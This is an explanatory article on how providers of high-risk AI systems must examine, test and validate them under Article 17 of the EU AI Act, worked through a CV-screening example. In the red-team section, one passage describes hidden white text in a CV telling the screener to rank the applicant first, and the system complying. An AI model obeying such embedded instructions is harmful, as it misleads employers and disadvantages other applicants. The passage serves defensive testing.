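# Examination, testing and validation of high-risk AI systems: what must be checked, how often and by whom

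## The legal duty and the systems it covers

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, though many of its rules start later. The Act bans a few uses of AI, attaches transparency duties to some others and leaves most software alone. Apart from the bans, its heaviest obligations concern high-risk AI systems. One of these obligations, in Article 17(1)(d), requires the supplier to examine, test and validate the system before, during and after its development, under written procedures and at a frequency that it has set in advance. The clause leaves almost every practical question to the supplier.

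### Which systems are high-risk

The use of a system decides whether it is high-risk. The size of the model and the technique behind it make no difference.

Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses in eight areas, among them biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement. The list includes software that grades students' exams and software that banks use to score people's creditworthiness. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as medical devices, lifts and toys. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is one of those products, or a safety component of one, and the product law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. A program that looks for tumours in hospital scans is a typical case because it is itself a medical device.

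*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", narrowed the Act's definition of "safety component" in July 2026. According to its recitals, a component has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. AI that only optimises performance or adds convenience has no such function, even inside a regulated product. So a system that stops a lift when something blocks the doors has a safety function, but one that plans the lift's stops to shorten queues does not.

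Recruitment software comes under point 4(a) of Annex III, which covers systems that analyse and filter job applications. The European Commission's *Employment* page, part of its help desk for the Act, gives automated job matching and ranking tools as examples. The Commission worries that AI in hiring may perpetuate old patterns of discrimination. Its draft guidelines on classification, from May 2026, explicitly mention CV screening, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, though the draft may change.

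Article 6(3) exempts Annex III systems that only carry out a narrow procedural task, do preparatory work, or improve something a person has already finished. A CV screener is unlikely to qualify. In one of its worked examples, the European Commission denies the exemption to a system that evaluates candidates, because the system's recommendations directly affect which candidates employers see. Adding a human reviewer doesn't help much either. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* interprets the draft guidelines to mean that human involvement matters only as evidence that the system's task really is procedural or preparatory.

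### Providers and deployers

Article 17 binds the provider, which is the person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and then places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A company can therefore be the provider of software that a contractor wrote, whether or not the company charges for it. A deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority in a professional activity. Article 17 does not bind deployers, though they have other duties under the Act.

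Suppose a company of twelve people sells a CV-screening system to employers. The company is the provider and its customers are the deployers. The system handles 2,000 applications a month, and the company declares an error rate of 5%, which would mean about 100 errors a month. People re-check 200 of the decisions each month. The system is high-risk because it filters job applications, and the re-check, though useful, doesn't change that. The company needs written testing procedures under the same clause as a multinational that makes medical scanners.

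### What Article 17 requires

Under the Act, a quality management system is the set of written policies, procedures and instructions that a provider uses to ensure that its high-risk systems comply. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 17* lists thirteen elements, (a) to (m), that a quality management system must contain at a minimum. Several concern how the product is made: a compliance strategy that includes managing changes (a), methods for design and design verification (b), methods for development, quality control and quality assurance (c), the technical standards that the provider applies (e) and data handling (f). Others cover risk management (g), post-market monitoring (h), serious incident reporting (i), communication with authorities, customers and others (j), record-keeping (k), resources (l) and an accountability framework (m).

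Point (d) covers "examination, test and validation procedures" before, during and after development, and "the frequency with which they have to be carried out". Design verification under (b) and quality control under (c) will often use the same tests, and monitoring under (h) supplies much of the evidence about a system already in use. Point (d) contains nothing about who does the testing. However, the accountability framework under (m) must set out the responsibilities of management and staff for every element on the list, so a provider still has to write down who is responsible for testing.

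Point (d) does not specify any tests or metrics. It sets no testing interval, whether by time or by the number of decisions a system makes. It also sets no minimum team size and does not require the testers to be anyone other than the developers. Presumably this is deliberate, since the same clause has to cover lifts, tumour detectors and CV screeners, and a figure that suited one would be unsuitable for another. Other articles, especially Article 9 on risk management, add some detail, but none of them provides a testing schedule.

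The clause still sets three requirements. A provider must have written procedures, so good test results alone are not enough. The procedures must include how often tests are done, so testing only when staff have time does not comply. They must also cover the period after development, which a single round of tests before launch cannot do, however thorough. The CV-screening company's 200 monthly re-checks could well form part of what (d) requires after release, but only if the company has written down what the reviewers compare, why the number is 200 and why the interval is a month.

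The rest of Article 17 adjusts the duty for particular providers. Its second paragraph makes implementation proportionate to the size of the organisation, but every provider must keep the rigour needed for compliance. A provider that already runs a quality system under a sectoral law, as makers of medical devices do, may include the thirteen elements in that system. The Act treats financial institutions that comply with the internal governance rules of EU financial services law as meeting the quality management duty, except for risk management, post-market monitoring and incident reporting. Point (d) is not among those exceptions, so a bank that builds its own credit-scoring system can meet it through its existing governance rules.

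### Harmonised standards and EN 18286

EU product law normally fills this kind of gap with harmonised standards. The legislator writes the requirement in general terms, and European standardisation bodies work out the technical detail at the Commission's request. For the AI Act, these bodies are CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and for electrotechnical standardisation, which set up a joint committee on AI in 2021. The Commission reviews each published standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal.

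The citation gives the standard its legal force. Authorities must presume that a provider following a cited standard complies with the requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity"). The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards explains that this moves the burden of proof to the public authorities. If the CV-screening company has followed the standard, an inspector who doubts its quality management system has to show what is wrong with it. Harmonised standards are voluntary, so the company may use other means instead, but it must then show that they are good enough and, under point (e) of Article 17, describe them.

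The standard for Article 17 is EN 18286:2026, *Artificial intelligence – Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Accounts written in 2026 differ on its status because it changed within a few months. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert dates its adoption by CEN and CENELEC to 12 July 2026. *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), published that month, describes the citation as expected later in the year. The Commission cited EN 18286 in October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, so the presumption of conformity is now available. Digital Policy Alert gives 14 October 2026 as the date from which the standard applies, and *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es, 2026) reports that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October.

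EN 18286 gives providers a recognised structure for the procedures that point (d) requires. It applies to every sector and covers how an organisation defines, runs and maintains its quality management system, including the documents it keeps, such as test records. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says the standard "changes everything", which is too strong, because quality management is only one of the ten areas in which the Commission asked for standards. The others are risk management, data governance, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. The October 2026 update of *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the European Parliament's research service, lists EN 18286 as the only published standard for high-risk systems, with the rest still in development. A provider would most naturally look to standards on accuracy and robustness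 for guidance on how to measure an error rate, but no cited standard covers either.

The ISO/IEC 42001 certificates that some companies already hold do not give them a presumption of conformity with the Act. The European Commission found that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, do not match the quality management system that the Act requires, so it asked for a new European standard.

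The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that in late November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, also called for more openness about how the organisations draft AI standards. According to CEN-CENELEC, the consumer organisation ANEC took part in the work on EN 18286 from the beginning. The complaint still has some weight, because the statute gives so little detail that the committees drafting the standards decide much of what it means in practice.

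### Why the dates moved

The duty starts on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including the CV screener, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I. The Digital Omnibus postponed these dates from 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027.

Late standards were a large part of the reason for the postponement. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and, according to the European Parliament, the extended one of August 2025. The second recital of the Omnibus says the compliance burden was "heavier than expected" because of this delay and because member states were slow to set up their supervisory authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment. Without the postponement, providers of Annex III systems would have had to comply in August 2026 without any cited standard to follow.

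In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus left this as it was. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and concludes that the delay only gave Brussels more time. Her criticism is fair as far as Article 17 goes. The consolidated text marks only the paragraph on proportionality in that article as amended, where the legislator added a mention of small and mid-sized firms, and point (d) is as vague as it was in 2024.

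Still, providers lacked time, among other things. EN 18286 became citable ten weeks after the old Annex III deadline and more than thirteen months before the new one, so the postponement achieved its stated purpose for quality management. Whether it does the same for accuracy and robustness depends on when those standards arrive. If they are delayed again, providers will still have no recognised way to measure their test results in December 2027, although they will have one for organising the tests.

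### Who checks the provider's procedures

Every high-risk system must go through a conformity assessment before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. The Act has two procedures of its own. Under internal control, in Annex VI, the provider itself verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17 and that the technical documentation shows compliance. Under Annex VII, a notified body, which is an outside organisation officially designated for this work, examines the documentation. In the text that artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, it also decides whether the quality management system satisfies Article 17, so an outsider reads the testing procedures before release.

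| System | Procedure | Duty applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8, including recruitment | Internal control | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex III, point 1 (biometrics) | Internal control or notified body, at the provider's choice, if it has applied harmonised standards in full; otherwise notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under Annex I, Section A, such as medical devices | The procedure in the product's own law, usually with a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

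The choice for biometric systems in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43* is mostly theoretical for now, because it depends on standards that do not exist yet. Under the version of Article 43 on the legal site Springlex, a market surveillance authority replaces the notified body where police, immigration or asylum authorities are to use the system. The rules for Annex I products may also change, because the Omnibus lets the Commission limit particular requirements of the Act where a product law already gives equivalent protection.

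Providers of systems under points 2 to 8 of Annex III must carry out the assessment themselves. The CV-screening company therefore assesses its own system, and no outsider has to read its testing procedures before the first customer uses the system. This is cheaper and faster than hiring a notified body, but the first independent reader may be a market surveillance authority that has received a complaint, perhaps a year or two after the tests. The company then has to defend choices that nobody outside questioned at the time, including why it settled on 200 re-checks a month.

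### The Spanish guide

The fullest official account of point (d) so far is in guide no. 4, on quality management, from the Spanish agency for the supervision of AI (AESIA, 2025). The guide is part of a series on the Act and grew out of Spain's pilot regulatory sandbox, in which companies work through the Act's requirements with authorities and experts. It covers the thirteen elements one by one, illustrates them with a fictitious company, and includes a section of about a page on point (d).

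On that page, AESIA fills part of the gap that the Act leaves by advising the provider to name a team that runs the tests, produces the evidence and validates the results. The team can be a large quality assurance group or a small red/blue team, in which some members try to make the system fail while others detect and repair the failures. It should be separate from the developers. According to the guide, Article 17 has no requirements for deployers, but a deployer that takes part in developing the system should adopt the provider's measures. This would apply to an employer that helps retrain the CV screener on its own hiring records.

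The guide is not binding, and AESIA states at the front that its advice does not replace or develop the legislation. A provider can depart from the guide without breaking the law. Following it brings no presumption of conformity, and a supervisor in another member state may disagree with it. The guide is still useful as evidence of what one supervisor regards as good practice, and it is a sensible place to start because few other authorities have written anything comparable on point (d).

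The guide is also slightly out of date. The current revision dates from 10 December 2025, seven months before the Omnibus, and AESIA promised to update it once the amendment had passed. It uses the old wording of the paragraph on proportionality and treats the quality management standard as a draft. It also gives the standard's number as prEN 18228 instead of EN 18286. The Omnibus did not change the text of point (d), so the advice on testing is not outdated in the same way.

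## What examination, testing, verification and validation each mean

The Act doesn't define "examination", "test" or "validation", which appear in Article 17(1)(d), or "verification", which appears in Article 17(1)(b). These words mean different things. A company can test a system hundreds of times without validating it, and it can find a serious fault by examination before there is anything to test.

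The most useful definitions come from the quality management standard. CEN/CLC JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, released the draft, *prEN 18286* (2025), for comment in October 2025. The final version, EN 18286, appeared nine months later, and its wording may differ. The draft defines verification and validation and takes a definition of "test procedure" from an international standard on software testing, but it does not define examination. Its clause on the life cycle repeats point (d) almost word for word and refers the reader to clause 8.4, "Verification and validation", which has no separate set of rules on examination.

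### Collecting evidence and drawing conclusions

Examination and testing are ways of collecting evidence. Verification and validation are conclusions that a provider draws from it.

Examination means inspecting documents, data, code or a design without running the system. The CEN/CLC JTC 21 draft supports this reading indirectly, because its notes on verification list inspection, document review and alternative calculations as sources of evidence and mention testing separately. At the CV-screening company, a reviewer might read the instructions recruiters followed when labelling old applications, or check that the user manual states the 5% error rate. The reviewer compares the material with a written requirement or, if there is none, with professional judgement. The output is a list of findings about a specific version of the item examined.

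Testing means running the system, or part of it, under set conditions and comparing the result with an expected one. Under clause 8.4, test plans must contain "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting results, and must describe the conditions well enough for someone else to repeat the test. AESIA also wants each test record to show both the expected and the actual results. If the CV company runs its system on 500 applications with known correct outcomes and counts 22 wrong decisions, it compares the error rate of 4.4% with a limit of 5%.

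Verification means confirming with evidence that the system meets its specified requirements. In the draft, the provider translates the law into requirements for its own system, then translates those into specifications that a team can build to. The Act's general accuracy requirement might become "no more than 5% wrong decisions on the vacancies we serve", and then "no more than 5% wrong on our reference set of 500 CVs". Verification checks the system against the last of these, so it will not reveal whether the reference set is a poor sample of the vacancies.

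Validation means confirming with evidence that the system is fit for its intended purpose. CEN/CLC JTC 21 takes its formal definition from a vocabulary of measurement science, which defines validation as verification in which the specified requirements are also "adequate for an intended purpose". The accompanying example is a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water, which a laboratory can also validate for human serum by showing that the same procedure suits that liquid. By this definition, every validated system is also verified, but not every verified system is validated. AESIA draws the same distinction in its advice on robustness, where verification checks the system against its design and validation checks it against its intended purpose.

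| | What the team looks at | What it compares this with | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examination | Documents, data, code or design | Written requirements or expert judgement | Findings about a named version |
| Test | The running system, or part of it | An expected result | The expected and actual results |
| Verification | Evidence from examinations and tests | The specifications | A conclusion on whether the system meets them |
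| Validation | The same evidence, plus evidence about conditions of use | The intended purpose | A conclusion on fitness, and a risk evaluation based on it |

One exercise can serve several of these purposes, and the draft explicitly allows providers to combine verification with validation. If three recruiters at a customer's office try the screener on real vacancies for a week, the company is running a test. It can use the error count to help verify the system, and use what it learns about whether the recruiters understood or ignored the ranking to help validate it.

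AESIA uses these terms less carefully for cybersecurity, where it treats security assurance as examination, testing and validation at once. This reasonably describes security work, in which people constantly probe the system. But a provider that copies this approach into its procedures will struggle to show an inspector which activity covers which part of point (d).

### Validation data and validation

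"Validation" has another meaning in machine learning, and the Act uses that meaning too. Article 3 defines validation data as data used to evaluate a trained system and tune its settings and learning process, partly to prevent overfitting, in which a model memorises its examples and does badly on new ones. It defines testing data as data used for an independent evaluation to confirm the system's expected performance before release. These definitions matter mainly for the data governance rules in Article 10.

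Article 17 concerns something broader. CEN/CLC JTC 21 added a note to its definition to distinguish the procedure from the machine-learning datasets that share its name, evidently because it expected confusion.

Suppose the CV company's data scientists have 20,000 past applications with the recruiters' decisions attached. They train twelve versions of the model on 14,000 of them and set aside 3,000 as validation data and 3,000 as testing data. They choose the version with the lowest error rate on the validation data, 4.1%. Its error rate on the testing data is 4.8%. A rise like this is normal, because the best of twelve versions usually scored well on the validation data partly by luck. The team then writes in its procedures that it performs validation on the validation set at every training run, and considers point (d) done.

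The team used the 4.1% figure only to choose a version. The 4.8% figure is better evidence because the team didn't use the testing data to make that choice, and the company can use it to verify the 5% limit. But all the data came from the same 20,000 applications. If past customers never advertised for nurses, neither figure covers applications for nursing jobs. No recruiter has tried the finished product either, although the draft requires validation to take account of the instructions for use.

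The procedure would also lapse at release, because tuning stops when the company ships the product. A check that depends on training runs may then not happen again for a year, although point (d) explicitly covers the period after development. An inspector would find a well-documented procedure called "validation" for a different activity. The simplest precaution is to call the machine-learning step "tuning" in all the company's written procedures and keep "validation" for the check on fitness for purpose.

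### Hard cases on the CV screener

Suppose the screener makes 100 wrong decisions on 2,000 applications in a month, which is the 5% that its specification allows. Forty of those applications were for jobs in care homes, which nobody thought about when writing the requirements, and the system got 16 of them (40%) wrong. It made 84 errors on the other 1,960 applications, or about 4.3%, so the problem with care-home jobs doesn't show in the overall error rate. The company has verified the system against its specification, but it can't validate the system for care-home jobs.

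Whether this matters legally depends on what the company has told people. The Act's definition of intended purpose, which the draft repeats, covers sales material as well as instructions. If the company advertises on its website that the tool screens applicants for "any vacancy", the intended purpose includes care homes. If the company has limited the product to office jobs, the employer is using it outside that purpose, but this doesn't fully protect the company because the draft requires test plans to cover reasonably foreseeable misuse too. It is easy to foresee that a care-home operator with office staff will use one tool for all its vacancies. Narrowing the stated purpose is a legitimate and inexpensive fix, provided the sales team sticks to it.

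A reviewer can find faults in data much earlier, before any model exists. For example, the reviewer goes through the applications that the company plans to train on and finds that only 6% of those for engineering jobs came from women, and that past recruiters marked down almost everyone with a career break. The reviewer has examined the data but not tested anything, because there is no system to run. Examining data at this stage is probably the most natural meaning of "before" development in point (d).

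The examination can't show how a model trained on this data will behave. The model might reproduce the recruiters' habit, exaggerate it or largely ignore it, so the company still needs to test it later. The test doesn't replace the examination, though. If the testing data has the same gap, it will include too few women engineers for errors on their applications to change the average error rate much. And if the test treats the recruiters' decisions as the correct answers, a model that marks down career breaks will score well.

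Red-team findings are harder to classify. Suppose a red-team member hides a line of white text in a CV, instructing the screener to rank this applicant first, and the CV goes to the top. Nobody had set an acceptance threshold for hidden text, but this is still a test in the ordinary sense, because someone ran the system under known conditions and knew that invisible text should not change a ranking. The test doesn't need a percentage, since the draft allows suitable measures other than numbers.

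The finding is best understood as evidence against validation, because the company's requirements left out something that the purpose needs. It can't count as a failed verification, since the company had specified nothing about hidden text, but it shouldn't be recorded as a pass either. Article 15 of the Act already requires high-risk systems to resist manipulation, so the company overlooked a legal requirement when it wrote its own. It should now write the missing requirement and turn the attack into a repeatable test, for example with 50 altered CVs, none of which may rise in the ranking. If a red-team exercise finds nothing and the testers did not list the attacks they tried, it shows only that those testers did not break the system in the time they had.

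### The LIST and RISE framework

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) divides the Act's duties for high-risk systems into 11 requirements, 48 sub-requirements and 66 checking activities. Seven of the requirements follow the ethics guidelines of an EU expert group, and the other four are quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. The paper, by researchers at the Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology (LIST) and the Research Institutes of Sweden (RISE), gives companies a way to look for gaps in their checks.

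The framework sorts each activity by method and by target. The method is either a control, which covers governance, documentation and organisational safeguards, or a test, which is an empirical evaluation under specified conditions. The target is the data, the model, the processes or the final product, and an activity can have more than one. The table gives one example from the framework for each combination.

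| Target | Control | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Tracking versions of datasets | Looking for groups that the data under-represents |
| Model | Keeping standard documentation on the model | Checking that confidence scores match performance |
| Processes | Internal audits | Stress testing with extreme loads and unusual cases |
| Final product | Telling users about the system's limitations | Watching for anomalies and new hazards after release |

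Of the 66 activities, 53 are controls and 13 are tests. Under quality management, which covers testing procedures, Buscemi and colleagues list only process controls: a quality policy, controlled documents, internal audits and continuous improvement. They also link accountability to Article 17, and there too they list controls, such as responsibility charts and version-controlled records, but no tests. As part of quality management, point (d) therefore formally falls into a single cell of the table. That fits the duty to have written procedures, but carrying out those procedures involves more of the table. Tests under point (d) can fall into any of the four cells in the right-hand column, and examining a dataset's documentation or the user manual also involves the controls. The CV company should therefore plan its checks using the whole table, not only the rows that the framework assigns to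 Article 17.

The framework's categories also differ from the Act's terms. Under the framework, looking for under-represented groups in a dataset is a test because it is empirical, even though nobody runs the system. The reviewer who counted women engineers was therefore carrying out an examination under point (d) and a test under the framework. A company can use either vocabulary, but mixing them in its records will cause trouble.

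Buscemi and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their mapping. They describe it as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive, and their breakdown of the law as one possible interpretation. The four targets overlap in practice, and they left out detail about the stages of development to keep the scheme simple. The mapping does not cover sector-specific standards, such as those for medical devices and cars, and the harmonised standards were still unfinished when they wrote.

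The framework's only case study is an ongoing project at the Swedish vehicle maker Scania, on an AI system that detects cyberattacks on networks inside vehicles. It shows that engineers can fill in the scheme for a real product. But it is weak evidence that doing so catches faults, because many entries describe work still to do and the study gives no test scores or acceptance thresholds. Like Article 17, the framework doesn't set testing intervals. Internal audits are to be "periodic", so providers still have to choose the intervals themselves.

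### Whether tests can measure fundamental rights

The framework counts fairness metrics, which compare a system's results across protected groups, as tests of fundamental rights, but it counts assessing whether the design respects fundamental rights in general as a control. This division reflects a dispute about how much of a right any metric can capture.

Article 9 of the Act, which covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have defined in advance. Metrics also reveal patterns that nobody would notice in individual decisions. If the screener shortlists 200 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women, each rejection may look reasonable even though the rates are 20% and 15%. The company can repeat the calculation after every update, and an inspector can check it much more easily than a written commitment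 to equality.

The main objection is that the result can depend on which metric somebody chooses. Suppose past recruiters judged exactly those 200 men and 150 women suitable, and the screener reproduces their judgements perfectly. It then makes no errors for either sex, so it treats them equally by error rates but unequally by shortlisting rates. Equalising the shortlists would mean overruling some of the recruiters' judgements, which would correct a bias if the recruiters were unfair but introduce errors if they were right. Nobody can tell from the data whether they were right, because the data consists of their judgements.

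EU equality law allows an employer to justify a criterion that puts one group at a disadvantage if the criterion serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. A ratio of shortlisting rates cannot establish whether a criterion meets those conditions. Severity is also hard to quantify. CEN/CLC JTC 21 notes that its definition of severity does not imply a numerical measure. For rights, it lists considerations such as the nature of the harm, the number of people at risk, whether anyone can remedy the harm and whether those affected are under 18. Combining these into a single score would require weights, and it is unclear who would have the authority to set them.

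These objections are convincing against a pass mark for fundamental rights, but much less convincing against using metrics at all. A gap between 20% and 15% is a good reason to investigate, even if it doesn't prove discrimination. But equal rates would not show that the screener respects applicants' privacy or gives them a fair chance to contest a rejection. The CV company would do best to use a fairness threshold to decide when to investigate.

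The draft of EN 18286 combines measurement with consultation. Its annex on fundamental rights advises providers to identify the groups that a system could harm and to consult them from inception through examination, testing and validation. Consultation can help define which risks are acceptable, and it may lead the provider to change the intended purpose. If direct consultation is impossible, the provider can consult independent experts such as human rights organisations. Once the provider knows the potential impacts, it can measure how large they are, if the people concerned have been informed and have expressly consented.

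In its draft, CEN/CLC JTC 21 gives the example of a system to recruit or manage workers, and calls it "essential" to consult workers and their representatives during development so that the provider knows which impacts to investigate. For the CV company, a works council or a group of older jobseekers might point out the problem with career breaks before anyone had thought of a metric for it.

However, this advice has little legal force. The annex is informative, and clause 8.4 says only that the provider "should consider" consultation, but uses "shall" for test plans and acceptance measures. A provider could therefore consult nobody and still conform to the clause that covers point (d).

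## Checks before and during development, up to release

The Act sets out what a provider's checks must show in Article 9 on risk management and testing, Article 10 on data, and Article 15 on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The only fixed deadline in these articles is release. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires a provider to test a high-risk system during development "as appropriate", and in any event before placing it on the market or putting it into service.

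Under Article 9(6), testing helps the provider choose measures against the risks it has found, and ensures that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose and meets the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. The need to choose measures is a good reason to start testing early. Article 9(5) requires the provider to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then to control what remains, and to inform and, where appropriate, train the deployers. If the CV-screening company discovers a week before launch that its system marks down career breaks, it will be tempted to put a warning in the manual and leave the design alone.

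### From risks to requirements

Before development, the provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in intended use and under foreseeable misuse. Article 9(3) limits this to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The provider therefore has to consider whether a ranking reinforces a recruiter's prejudice, but not the recruiter's own prejudice at interview. The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups, which matters for the CV company if its customers advertise apprenticeships.

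Each risk then needs a requirement that somebody can check. In its quality management guide, AESIA advises providers to base the design on risk measures as well as technical and functional needs, and to have the teams review the link regularly. The CV company, for example, could turn the risk that "the system may disadvantage people with career breaks", which is untestable in that form, into the requirement that "a career break alone must not change whether the system shortlists an applicant". The test could use 200 pairs of CVs that differ only in the break, and allow the result to change in at most 2% of pairs.

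The same guide recommends that at this stage the provider list the system's assets and the people who deal with them, and involve its data protection officer in the security planning. For the screener, the assets include the model, the old applications and the customers' accounts. Without this list, a penetration tester may test only the website and overlook the training data.

### Metrics and probabilistic thresholds

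Article 9(8) requires the provider to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that are appropriate to the intended purpose. The Act doesn't explain "probabilistic". The simplest interpretation is a limit on how often something may go wrong, such as 5% of decisions. A stricter one also specifies how sure the provider must be that the true rate is below the limit.

The two interpretations can give different results. The CV company's system made 22 errors in 500 applications, a rate of 4.4%, which satisfies a simple 5% limit. But a system with a true error rate of 6% would do at least this well roughly one time in thirteen, so the result doesn't show with 95% confidence that the true rate is under 5%. I would hesitate to claim that the law requires the stricter interpretation, but it's better practice, and the larger sample it needs is practical for software that processes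 thousands of CVs.

The choice of metric matters as much as the limit. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a popular job and 40 of them are suitable. A program that rejects everyone makes 40 errors, or 4%, and passes. A program that finds 36 of the 40 but also shortlists 50 unsuitable people makes 54 errors, or 5.4%, and fails, even though only this second program is useful to an employer. The company therefore needs a second limit, such as missing at most 10% of suitable applicants. It also has to decide beforehand whether a version must meet both limits or whether doing well on one can make up for failing the other.

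Fixing all this in advance stops the team from adjusting the pass mark to suit the result. A team that has just measured a 5.6% error rate can easily persuade itself that 6% was always a reasonable limit. The plan should also set the number of attempts, because repeated testing can let a system pass by chance. If the screener's true error rate is 5.5%, it has about a 35% chance of passing a 5% limit on a random sample of 500 applications. If the team draws a new sample after each failure and changes nothing else, the chance of at least one pass in four attempts is over 80%.

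"Prior" in Article 9(8) means before the test, not necessarily before development. In its guide to robustness, AESIA (2025) accepts that a provider may settle some threshold values during development. This is fine for a setting such as the score above which the screener shortlists an applicant, but choosing the acceptance threshold after seeing the test results would be hard to reconcile with the Act. A provider can still revise an acceptance threshold that turns out to be unrealistic, as long as it records the reason and then tests on fresh data.

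Providers have no official accuracy figure to copy. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and leaves benchmarks to future work that the Commission is to encourage. However, the provider must declare the system's accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must give the levels against which the system was tested and validated, along with any foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. The CV company's declared 5% therefore has to come from a test, and if scanned CVs double the error rate, the company has to include that in the manual.

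### Examining the data

Article 10 applies to training, validation and testing data, or only to testing data if the system involves no training. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete. The data must also suit the place and setting in which the system is used. For example, the company may learn little about applicants in Finland from even an excellent set of Spanish CVs.

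The provider has to examine where the data came from, how people labelled them, what is missing and what biases they may contain. For personal data, it also has to examine why they were originally collected. It must also state its assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". The CV company would have to write down that it treats a recruiter's past decision as a measure of an applicant's suitability, an assumption that somebody will probably then question.

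Checking for bias may require sensitive data. The company can compare results for men and women without special permission under the Act, but ethnicity and disability are among the special categories that EU data protection law protects most strictly. The Omnibus moved the rule on using such data for bias detection from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a. Under the text published in the Official Journal, a provider may use such data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. It must restrict access and re-use, record why the processing was necessary, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. It may not give other parties access, which seems to rule out sending the data to an outside fairness auditor.

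AESIA says in its accuracy guide that the testing data must never contain samples from the training data, and that a team comparing two models should prepare the data identically for both and use the same test set. In one of the guide's examples, a provider building a detector of false complaints keeps the sets separate by computing a hash, a digital fingerprint, of each complaint's text. This catches only exact copies. If an applicant sends three employers slightly different versions of a CV, each version will have a different hash, so the CV company should split its data by applicant instead.

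The same provider collects equal numbers of complaints from every part of Spain. This helps reveal errors in small regions but distorts the average error rate. Suppose the screener is wrong on 4% of applications from clerks and 10% of those from accountants, and clerks send 90% of applications. The error rate in use would be 4.6%, but a test set with equal numbers of each would give 7%, so the company could reject a system that meets its limit. The team can keep the equal numbers if it weights the results by each group's share of real cases before comparing them with the limit.

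### Accuracy during development

The Act requires an accurate system but doesn't prescribe how to develop one, so the rest of this stage is mostly advice. AESIA groups this advice under accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and recommends that providers check all three at each step of development.

A baseline gives an accuracy figure context. AESIA's accuracy guide recommends comparing the system with suitable reference models, not only trivial ones such as a program that always gives the most common answer. The CV company might use a simple keyword counter as a baseline. If the counter gets 5.2% of decisions wrong and a large neural network gets 4.8% wrong, the company should ask whether the network is worth its extra cost and opacity. The guide also recommends removing components one at a time (ablation) to see whether each contributes.

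Overfitting needs a separate check because it makes results look better than they are. The main rule is that no information from the testing data may influence the settings. AESIA suggests nested cross-validation as one method. The team divides its development data into, for example, five parts and sets one aside. It chooses the settings using the other four, measures accuracy on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been set aside once. The average accuracy shows how well the whole procedure works on unfamiliar cases, and the final testing data are not used.

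Automated tests then run whenever the team changes something. The guide includes tests of single components, stress tests and integration tests, which check that the components work together. Integration tests are especially useful for a CV screener. Suppose an update to the program that reads PDF files drops the right-hand column of two-column CVs. The system now rejects people whose work experience was in that column, but a team that tests only the model will miss this because the model is as accurate as before.

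### Robustness experiments

Robustness is the system's ability to maintain its performance when inputs or conditions are imperfect. AESIA recommends a cycle of six steps for testing it, which the CV company could apply to wording as follows:

1. Set the requirement and the metric. Rewording a CV without changing its meaning should change the shortlisting decision in at most 2% of cases.
2. Plan the experiment. The team will take 300 CVs and have someone rewrite about 5% of the words in each.
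3. Run it and record the data, settings and outputs.
4. Compare the results with the metric. Twelve decisions change, which is 4%.
5. Interpret them. Nine of the twelve CVs came from people who described their jobs in unusual terms.
6. Decide. The system fails, so the team adds more varied job titles to the training data and repeats the cycle.

The 5% figure comes from the guide's false-complaints example, in which the provider changes words at random. Random changes are a poor choice for CVs. If "nurse" becomes "driver", the decision should change, but the test would give a better score to a system whose decision stayed the same. The testers should change only details that are irrelevant to the job.

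These tests measure local robustness, which is how the system behaves around particular examples. Global robustness is a guarantee for every possible input within a defined range. According to the guide, both are important, but global properties are harder to specify when individual features, such as the words in a CV, have no clear meaning. A small company will probably have to rely on many local tests and be honest about their limits.

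Experiments can also usefully test how a system handles missing information. In AESIA's example of an employee promotion system, the provider anticipates that some staff will have incomplete records. The system lists these cases for a person to check, and it can also produce an alternative ranking that estimates the missing scores from those of colleagues with full records. The human check is safer, because an estimate based on colleagues who were never ill may be wrong for employees whose records are incomplete because of illness.

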